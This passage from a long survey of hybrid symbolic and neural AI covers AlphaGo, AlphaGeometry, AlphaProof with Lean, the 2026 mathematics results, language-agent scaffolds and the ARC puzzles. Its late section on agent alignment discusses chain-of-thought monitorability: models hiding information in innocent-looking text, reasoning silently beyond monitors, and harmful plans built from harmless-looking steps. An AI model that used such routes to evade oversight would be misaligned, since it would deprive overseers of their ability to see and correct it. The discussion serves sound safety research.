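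The 76% result has held up better, partly because "current approaches" kept changing. The report also listed missing abilities, of which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory for events. Voss and Jovanović had stressed continuous learning, which more training before release does not provide.

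### Do tools vindicate the hybrids?

From 2025 Marcus argued that AI companies had quietly adopted his view. In his post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that the newest language models were writing and running code to solve problems. Code is symbolic, and people wrote the interpreter that runs it. When xAI tested Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them.

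Marcus extended the argument in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to contributors other than Claude. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on its library mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that many people had written over several years. Marcus compared the achievement to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else, and doubted that the method would carry over to biology, business or robotics, where nothing comparable can check an answer.

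He is right about the ingredients. Mathlib is a kind of successor to Cyc, a huge store of hand-written knowledge in formal logic, in a field where people can state everything exactly. But his description of Lean as a system for "solving" problems overstates what it does. Lean can fill in routine steps and reject faulty ones, but Alpöge and Claude had to find the argument.

This vindicates the hybrid camp's weaker claim, that networks would do better with access to symbolic programs. Critics of deep learning had usually made a stronger claim, that networks could not reason reliably in the abstract and that people would have to supply the missing machinery. Tool use gives less support to this, because the model has learned when to write code, how to work out what the problem is and how to translate it. The tool is a general-purpose interpreter and contains no theory of the subject. Grok 4's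 tools also included web search, so not all of the 14 points came from symbolic calculation. The Olympiad models of 2025 did not use a checker.

Meanwhile, people have come to use the word "hybrid" very loosely. In his 2022 essay, Marcus was already applying it to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because people had designed how it represents three-dimensional structure. By that standard, the network that won ImageNet was also a hybrid, because people had designed its convolutions.

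A fair test would run the same model on the same problems with and without the symbolic part, but companies seldom publish enough for anyone to do this. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that they might be a step toward AGI, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked. OpenAI had not described the model's architecture, disclosed its failure rate, or said whether Lean only checked finished proofs or also guided the model as it wrote them.

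## Search and proof checking joined to neural networks, from Go to mathematics

DeepMind tested its neural network for the board game Go with and without a symbolic procedure, which gave some of the clearest measurements of what such a procedure adds to a network. The company later used much the same design to search for mathematical proofs.

### AlphaGo's tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to narrow the search. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, so the search can concentrate on promising moves.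 The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself. When the team had earlier trained it on whole games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

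A hand-written procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, combines the networks. It builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, taking the move with the highest score at each point.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add the new position and store the policy network's probabilities for the moves available there.
3. Judge that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game, which a much simpler program plays out to the end.
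4. Go back up the path, adding one visit to each move on it and including the new result in each move's average.

The score in the first step is

*Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)*

where *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is.

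Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 100. One move has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.1, and the search has tried it 40 times. It scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 10 / 41 ≈ 0.52. Another move has an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.4, and the search has tried it 9 times. It scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 10 / 10 = 0.85, so the search tries it next. If its average stays at 0.45, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after about 50 more tries the first move scores higher. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

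This is heuristic search much as Newell and Simon described it, except that the heuristics come from training. Soar also tries out moves on a copy of the situation, but it uses rules that people write for each task.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. After extra training through self-play, the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better in AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues think this was because people consider a wider range of good moves, while the extra training focused on finding the single best one.

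### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In 2017 DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from its Go program. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, did without human games, hand-designed descriptions of the board and fast games played to the end, and it merged the policy and value networks into one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists what remained: the rules of Go, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the grid, the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent, and the tree search.

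The network started with random weights and learned from the search. For example, if the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and spends 60% of its visits on that move, training shifts the network's probability towards 60%. Training also shifts the network's estimate of the winner towards the player who went on to win. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

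After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught one. That result fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson about search and learning.

DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and measured it on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without searching, slightly below the rating of the program that beat Fan Hui. The gap understates what search contributed, because the network had also learned from searches throughout its training.

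The same method soon worked for other games. *AlphaZero*, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, given only the rules. It needed a separate network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The method also depends on exact rules, which let the program work out the result of any move without making it, and people cannot write such rules for everyday settings such as a kitchen.

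### AlphaGeometry

Mathematics has exact rules too, but a proof can require something that isn't in the problem statement. In geometry this is often an extra point or line, chosen from infinitely many. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, divided the work between a symbolic deduction engine and a language model. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students.

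The engine applies hand-written rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one" until it finds nothing new. It also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances. For example, it can deduce that *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, since 2*b* and 2*d* both equal *a* + *c*. If the engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, the language model proposes a construction and the engine starts again.

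Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine gets stuck, and the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that their angles at B and C are equal.

The engine also produced the language model's training data. Trinh and colleagues had it deduce everything it could from nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. In 9 million of them, the proof used points that were not needed to state the theorem, and the language model learned to supply such points. People wrote the deduction rules and the program that generated the starting conditions, but supplied no example proofs.

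The test used 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without extra training on constructions | 23 |
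| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Hand-written algebra doubled the engine's score from 7 problems to 14. The trained language model added 11 more, for a total of 25, whereas GPT-4 added only one. An average IMO gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The language model also did better when it was trained on ordinary deductions as well as constructions, probably because a point's usefulness depends on what the engine can do with it.

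Wu's method, an older symbolic method from 1978, was stronger than this comparison suggested. It turns a figure into coordinates and a theorem into equations, so the theorem about the triangle above can be proved without thinking of the midpoint. With B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*), AB = AC means that (*x* + 1)² + *y*² = (*x* − 1)² + *y*², which gives *x* = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if *y* / (1 + *x*) = *y* / (1 − *x*), which is true when *x* = 0.

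Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems when allowed 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it in the geometry software JGEX and solved 15, 14 of them in less than five seconds each on a laptop. They could not translate four of the problems into the software's format. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 without a language model, and Wu's method together with the whole of AlphaGeometry solved 27.

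AlphaGeometry's lead over the best purely symbolic system therefore shrank from seven problems to four. On a test of 30 problems, that gap is too small to show that geometry at this level needs a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) later reported success with constructions chosen by heuristics. One drawback of Wu's method is that people cannot easily follow its proofs.

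The test also left out every problem that AlphaGeometry's restricted language could not express. With those included, the first version solved 54% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers extended the language to cover moving objects, among other things, and the improved system surpassed the average gold medallist.

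### AlphaProof and Lean

In most areas of mathematics, no engine can work out all the consequences of a problem in a few minutes. DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, used the proof checker Lean. In Lean, people or programs write a theorem as a formal statement and build its proof with commands called tactics. To prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", one tactic assumes that P and Q are true, another splits the goal into two, Q and P, and a third proves each one from the assumption. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

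Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof as a relative of AlphaZero, with tactics in place of moves. A network reads the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search uses almost the same selection rule as AlphaGo, but *Q* is higher when fewer steps remain. If each further step reduced *Q* by a tenth, a tactic that finished the proof would have a *Q* of 1, and one that left ten more steps would have 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because every part must be proved.

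The network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in the human-written proofs of Lean's library, mathlib. Lean then served three separate purposes.

The first was in training, where AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. A specially trained version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. In a test on 50 IMO problems, only 60% of Gemini's translations were correct, but such errors mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it.

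Lean also helped to find proofs. During a search, it ran every tactic the network suggested, rejected the invalid ones and returned the new goal after each valid one, so the network never had to track the state of the proof. Lean then checked the finished proof in an independent run and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, a program could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

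At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For each remaining statement, another model wrote a huge number of variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these before attempting the original. It solved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Each solution took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

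### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI scored high enough for gold without Lean or a geometry engine. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) contrasts them with the earlier systems, which relied on symbolic checking both to create training data and to search through possible steps. The 2025 models worked entirely in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems first.

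Expectations changed so quickly that the article on AlphaProof was out of date when *Nature* published it in November 2025. Hubert and colleagues wrote that the IMO had "so far remained out of reach for current LLMs", but the gold-level results had come four months earlier.

Those results seriously weakened the case that finding a hard proof requires formal machinery. They do not show that Lean was useless to AlphaProof, because the newer models differed in many other ways and were tested on different problems. Formal checking was also still clearly useful, because people had to read the 2025 proofs to check them, which is manageable for six problems but not for hundreds of research papers.

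### The mathematics results of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in a finite time. The company released the proof in both ordinary mathematical writing and Lean.

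TechSpot reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Formal verification then took another 17 hours, according to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026). This order suggests that Lean was used mainly to confirm an argument the agents had already found, although they may also have used it to test smaller steps along the way.

The mathematicians in dispute with OpenAI over credit had already published Lean versions of their own work when OpenAI announced the result to reporters, according to *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026). Lean could not settle the dispute, because a proof checker can show that each argument is valid but not whether one group drew on the other's ideas.

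A month later OpenAI released 722 papers, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and listed results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and conclude that OpenAI could not have used thousands of agents on each problem. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work did not consist of trying cases until one broke a rule.

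Leech and colleagues also wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, took up this point in November. Its *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share of papers with "some Lean code" at around 45%, and some of that code covers less than the paper does. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

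Mismatches can also be subtler. It is a famous open question whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "every even prime greater than 2" by mistake, Lean would accept a very short proof, because there are no such numbers. The kernel would be working correctly, but the proof would not answer the original question. Mistranslations of this kind did little harm in AlphaProof's training.

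The kernel can also have faults, and Xena mentions one soundness bug, the kind of error that can make the kernel accept a false proof. Still, the project regards Lean code as an important sign that a result is correct, if people test AI-written code first. By mid-November nobody had systematically tested the code for OpenAI's papers. OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had come with Lean code.

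### Hybrids, or networks with a tool?

AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof are hybrids. In each, a hand-written procedure controls the loop and calls a neural network, and the two parts achieve far more together than either does alone. AlphaGo Zero's network lost more than 2,000 Elo points when it played without search, and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 problems without the language model, compared with 25 with it. These results are much stronger than those of SAL or OpenCog, and defenders of hybrid systems can fairly count them as successes for their approach.

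However, none of the three has a hand-built model of thought like Soar's. Soar's designers specified memories, impasses and a way of learning that were meant to serve every task. DeepMind's researchers specified the rules of a game or proof language and a short formula for deciding what to try next. Lean's rules determine whether a step in a proof is valid, while AlphaProof learned to judge whether it is a good idea.

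The tree search is harder to classify. It is a hand-written method of looking ahead that worked for both board games and proofs, so it has some of the generality that Soar's designers wanted. But it doesn't cover memory, language or where goals come from, and the 2025 results suggest that a language model can find hard proofs without searching over formal steps.

For those models, and probably for the Navier–Stokes result, it is more accurate to say that a network found the proof and that any symbolic program was a tool. The main reason for caution is that symbolic programs may have contributed during training. AlphaGo Zero's network could play without search, but only because it had learned from search. Similarly, much of a language model's skill at writing proofs in plain English might come from training with a proof checker, and OpenAI and Google have not described their training in enough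 detail to rule this out.

People also do less of the work by hand. In 2024 experts had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, using a proof language that people had designed. People still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant.

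## Language agents: memory and planning built around a language model

Goertzel's OmegaClaw and the thousands of agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are language agents. A language model gets its knowledge from training, but it only turns one piece of text into another and keeps nothing between calls. To make an agent, programmers write a scaffold (also called a harness), an ordinary program that gives the model text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and stores the results.

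These scaffolds have ended up with many of the parts that Soar and ACT-R already had, including a working memory, long-term memories and a repeating decision cycle.

### One task through the loop

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, use a shop assistant to explain how to design an agent. Suppose a customer writes that they want running shoes like their last pair, but waterproof. The agent might proceed as follows:

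1. **Read.** The scaffold puts the message into working memory, next to the agent's standing instructions.
2. **Recall.** It searches the customer's past purchases and finds a wide shoe in size 42.
3. **Reason.** It copies the message and the purchase into a prompt. The model writes that it needs a wide, waterproof running shoe in size 42 and asks for a search of the catalogue, which sends the loop back to step 2.
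4. **Act.** The search finds two shoes. The model writes a reply recommending one of them, and the scaffold sends it.
5. **Store.** If the customer buys the shoes, the scaffold adds the sale to the record, where the agent can find it next time.

The designer also decides what the agent may change. This agent can add to the purchase history but can only read the catalogue, so a mistake by the model cannot alter the shop's stock.

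### ReAct and Generative Agents

The simplest widely copied loop is ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published in 2022. The model writes a thought and then an action, the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next thought. One test question was what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was designed for. The model looked up the remote on Wikipedia and found that the program was Front Row. Its first search for Front Row returned the wrong kind of result, so it searched again for the software and found that the keyboard's function keys also work.

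In a text game about household chores, ReAct completed 71% of the tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% for the same model choosing actions without written thoughts. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% when the model reasoned without looking anything up. Writing out thoughts helped the model choose actions, but a poor search could lead it to a wrong answer.

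ReAct has no long-term memory, so everything it knows about a task has to fit in the prompt. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, added one in *Generative Agents* (2023). They put 25 characters in a simulated small town, each run by a language model, and recorded everything that a character saw or did as a sentence in a list. The list soon grew too long for a prompt, so the scaffold gave each memory a score:

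*score = recency + importance + relevance*

The recency score falls by half a per cent for every game hour since the character last used the memory. The language model rates an event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happens, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a divorce near the top. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

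Suppose a character is choosing a present for a friend. A memory of eating breakfast an hour ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A two-day-old memory that the friend is allergic to chocolate might score 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.2, so it goes into the prompt first. ACT-R's activation formula also favours recent memories that fit the situation, but it counts every past use of a memory and has no importance rating.

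The characters also reflected: when enough important events had accumulated, the scaffold had the model draw general conclusions from them and stored these as new memories. The characters planned each day and divided the plan into smaller and smaller steps. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. The scores below come from a rating system similar to Elo.

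| Version | Believability |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| People writing answers as the character | 22.95 |
| Without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The score fell each time the researchers removed a part, and most when they removed the memory. The human score is less impressive as a benchmark because the crowdworkers who wrote the answers knew the character only from a replay of its life and its list of memories. The test also measured how convincing the characters were in an interview, not how well they could get things done.

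### CoALA: agents described in the terms of Soar

By 2023 there were dozens of agents, and their builders used different words for the same parts. Sumers and colleagues proposed a common description, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), based largely on Soar.

Their starting point is that production rules were originally rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A rule such as *XYZ → XWZ* replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. A language model also rewrites strings. Given a prompt X, it returns X followed by a continuation Y, and it assigns a probability to every possible Y. On this view the model is a huge collection of production rules that nobody had to write, and a prompting technique is a sequence of them. For example, a scaffold can ask for an answer, add a request to criticise the answer, and then ask for a better one. CoALA maps the other parts like this:

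| Part | Soar | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Symbols describing the current situation | Data the scaffold keeps between calls, some of which it copies into the prompt |
| Memory for skills | Production rules | The model's weights and the scaffold's code |
| Memory for facts | A graph of linked symbols | Documents or notes, which the agent may be able to add to |
| Memory for events | Snapshots of past situations | A log of what the agent saw and did |
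| Decision cycle | Rules propose and compare operators, and a fixed procedure selects one | The model or the code proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one |

In CoALA, the prompt, or context, is only the part of an agent's working memory that the model receives on a given call, although the term "working memory" is often used for the prompt itself.

Language agents differ in which actions they can take and how they choose among them. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, has 551 fixed skills and no memory it can write to. Its language model estimates how useful each skill would be, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates whether the skill would succeed from where the robot is standing. ReAct can write any action but never compares one with another.

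Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, comes closest to Soar's chunking. After it works out how to do a task, it stores the solution as a small named program, such as "craftStoneSword", that later programs can call. Soar forms chunks as a by-product of its reasoning, whereas Voyager uses a language model to write each program, tries it in the game, and keeps it once the model's check indicates that the task is done.

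The comparison between rules and model outputs is the loosest part of CoALA. A programmer can read the Soar rule that proposed an action and change it without changing the others, but nobody can list the rules in a language model. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the models are opaque and hard to control. Soar also registers an impasse when its knowledge does not settle a choice, whereas a language model will produce another action even when there is no good basis for it.

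CoALA is a vocabulary and a set of design suggestions, and its designers did not test whether agents that follow it do better. They suggested writing as little code as possible and using it for general procedures, such as search, that make up for a known weakness in the model. They also warned against letting agents rewrite their own decision procedures, though they had not seen any agent do this.

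### What carried over and what is missing

Soar's researchers have approached the same question through "cognitive design patterns", solutions that recur across architectures built before the transformer. They look for these patterns in language agents and use the missing ones to predict what people will work on next.

The most detailed comparison, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026), looks for the characteristic mechanisms of ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and Clarion, in eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. It grades each match from 0, where only the idea is similar, to 4, where experience changes how the mechanism works in future. For instance, a framework that can store an agent's intentions gets a 2 if nothing in the program makes the agent act on them.

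Language agents have many of the mechanisms found in the older architectures. Some learn what to remember, recover from failures, build up skills or ask for help when they are uncertain. Fan and Lan often found no sign that the builders had taken these mechanisms from the older work, and concluded that many builders had arrived at similar solutions independently.

What they did not find were five combinations of mechanisms:

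- **Activation that does several jobs.** In ACT-R, one number affects both whether a memory comes back and how long that takes, and the result feeds into the choice of action.
- **Impasses that lead to learning.** Soar identifies what kind of decision has failed, and chunking stores the solution.
- **Competition for attention.** In LIDA, another architecture, processes compete for a small workspace, the winner's content goes to all the others, and the system learns what to let in.
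- **Lasting intentions.** In belief–desire–intention systems, an agent sticks to a plan until a stated condition tells it to reconsider.
- **Uncertainty that controls effort.** An agent would use its own uncertainty to decide how much computing to spend, when to interrupt itself and when to stop.

A sixth candidate was dropped because an existing system, GraSP, already combined choosing, checking and repairing skills. Each ingredient of the other five exists somewhere, but no system in the sample combines all the ingredients of any one candidate.

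Fan and Lan offer this as a list of experiments, and it is a useful one. They do not claim that adding the missing combinations would make agents better. They assigned the grades themselves, and no one had yet checked them independently. An agent may also lack a mechanism because it does not need it. For example, ACT-R models retrieval times to match human reaction times, which an agent working as a shop assistant does not need to imitate.

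### Psychology and search as templates

CoALA left open how to choose a design. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that builders should take their designs from models of the mind and from older AI algorithms. There are too many possible designs to try them all, and in fields like healthcare there is seldom enough data to compare many. Builders tend to rely on intuition, although psychologists and computer scientists have already worked out how to break many of the same problems into parts.

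They define a template as a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which each box is a tool or a language model with a particular job and the arrows show where each output goes. One of their examples helps someone phrase a difficult message. The first model lists advice, others write candidate messages and describe the people who will read them, another simulates how those readers would react, and the last step picks the message they receive best. The design follows a theory of communication in which speakers choose their words by imagining a listener's response. People rated it above the alternatives tested.

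Another example, the Modular Agentic Planner, has six parts based on accounts of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a larger disc may not go on a smaller one, one model splits the task into subgoals and another proposes moves. A monitor rejects illegal moves, a predictor works out the position after a legal move, an evaluator rates that position, and a coordinator keeps track of the subgoals. Liu and colleagues report strong results on this puzzle and on a set of planning problems.

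Language agents can also borrow more loosely from cognitive architectures. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) describes an agent with four levels of thinking, from an instinctive response to a full evaluation of strategies, and bases them on ACT-R. ACT-R has no fixed levels, and in its account a person who practises a skill moves gradually from recalling facts to applying rules.

Tree of Thoughts (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2023) is a good test of a template from classical AI because it compares the same model with and without that template. The task was to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. The method prompts GPT-4 for possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether 24 still looks reachable from each result, keeps the best five and continues from there. In this example, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 finish the puzzle. This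 is the generate-and-test search from Newell and Simon's lecture, with GPT-4 both proposing the moves and supplying the heuristic.

GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard puzzles when it reasoned step by step in a single attempt, and 74% with the tree search. Part of that gain came from calling the model many more times, since when GPT-4 had 100 independent attempts at each puzzle, at least one was right for 49% of them. The tree search still solved considerably more, so the way the scaffold organised the attempts also mattered.

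Liu and colleagues base their case on examples like these, which show that templates can work, but not that a design from psychology beats one that a programmer invents or a computer finds by trial and error. They acknowledge that automatic methods have had successes. They also classify reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, as the simplest template, with a single box.

### Do stronger models make the scaffold unnecessary?

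The main argument against elaborate scaffolds is that reasoning models can generate a step, detect that it fails and go back within their own written reasoning, without a separate program to manage the search. They acquired through training something like the procedure that people wrote by hand for Tree of Thoughts, which is a small instance of Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

Sumers and colleagues anticipated this in 2023. They imagined a future GPT-N that lists its options, simulates each one and keeps its whole history in one very long prompt. A later model might do all of this inside its network and produce the next action without writing any intermediate text. They thought either extreme unlikely in the near future, but expected longer prompts to make long-term memory less important and better reasoning to allow longer plans.

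In 2024 a Princeton group built SWE-agent, which gave a language model special commands for viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 real software problems with these commands, but only 11% with an ordinary command line. A year later, members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which went back to the ordinary command line and had a core of about 100 lines of code. With newer models, it fixed about 65% of the problems in a related set.

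Only the 2024 experiment held the model constant, and the more elaborate scaffold clearly won. The later result does not isolate the effect of the scaffold, because both the models and the problems had changed, but it does show that a strong model can do well with very little scaffolding. It is still too early to call scaffolds irrelevant, since the harness also affects scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

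The argument against scaffolds is strongest for code that directs the model's reasoning, for instance by making it criticise its answer or consider five options, because a better model can learn to do this for itself. Training cannot replace code that stores last month's purchases, runs a search or prevents the agent from changing the catalogue, because a model that produces text cannot run a program or keep a customer's records between calls. In CoALA's terms, the decision procedure is likely to shrink while the memories and the connections to the outside world remain.

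### Are readable agents easier to align?

How much of an agent's thinking happens in the scaffold also matters for safety. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Seth Herd argued that agents with explicit parts could be easier to align with the goals people intend. Herd, who had worked on SAL, the combination of ACT-R and Leabra, compared the language model in an agent to the part of ACT-R that selects the next step.

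Herd notes that such an agent receives its goals in plain language, so a developer can put "avoid harm" and "accept correction" beside "book the flight", and the scaffold can repeat these goals as often as necessary. The agent also plans in plain language, so a person or another program can read the plan before the agent acts, and the scaffold can request human approval when a plan looks doubtful. Companies were likely to build such agents anyway because they would be useful, so Herd expected the safety measures to add little work, unlike proposals that would require developers to train their models differently.

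Herd warned that the records of an agent's thinking would soon be too long for people to read, that training might push a model to hide information in innocent-looking text, and that it would be a mistake to leave the agent to judge its own plans. But the argument depends most on the assumption that the model at the centre has no goals of its own and does little planning before it writes. Herd thought a model alone could not stop to think, because it had to make each decision in one pass through the network.

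With reasoning models, planning moved from the scaffold into the model's own text. Most of Herd's argument still held, since people could read that text. Models' growing ability to reason without writing it down is a greater difficulty for the argument.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning was better when the underlying model had lower perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty when predicting text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and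 training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. The post also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs its activity through the same layers several times and can therefore do more work before it writes a word. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend.

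These findings weaken Herd's central argument. Developers aim for lower perplexity when they train a model to predict text, so the unwritten reasoning comes with ordinary progress rather than from an unusual method they could avoid. A model that can reason silently may still write down its plans, particularly for long tasks, and Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect. But they expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable.

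People can still read the explicit parts of the scaffold. The scaffold can log every command, show which memories went into a prompt and block a payment until a person approves it. The log records what an agent did but not necessarily why, so it may give too little warning if a harmful plan consists of harmless-looking steps. The approval rule applies however the model explains its actions, as long as the agent cannot bypass the scaffold.

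## The ARC puzzles: program search against neural networks

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, on which the harness makes such a difference, are the latest version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published in 2019. His accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because people can give a system that skill by supplying enough practice data or hand-written knowledge. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Symbolic programs, neural networks and combinations of the two have competed on ARC since 2020.

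### One puzzle

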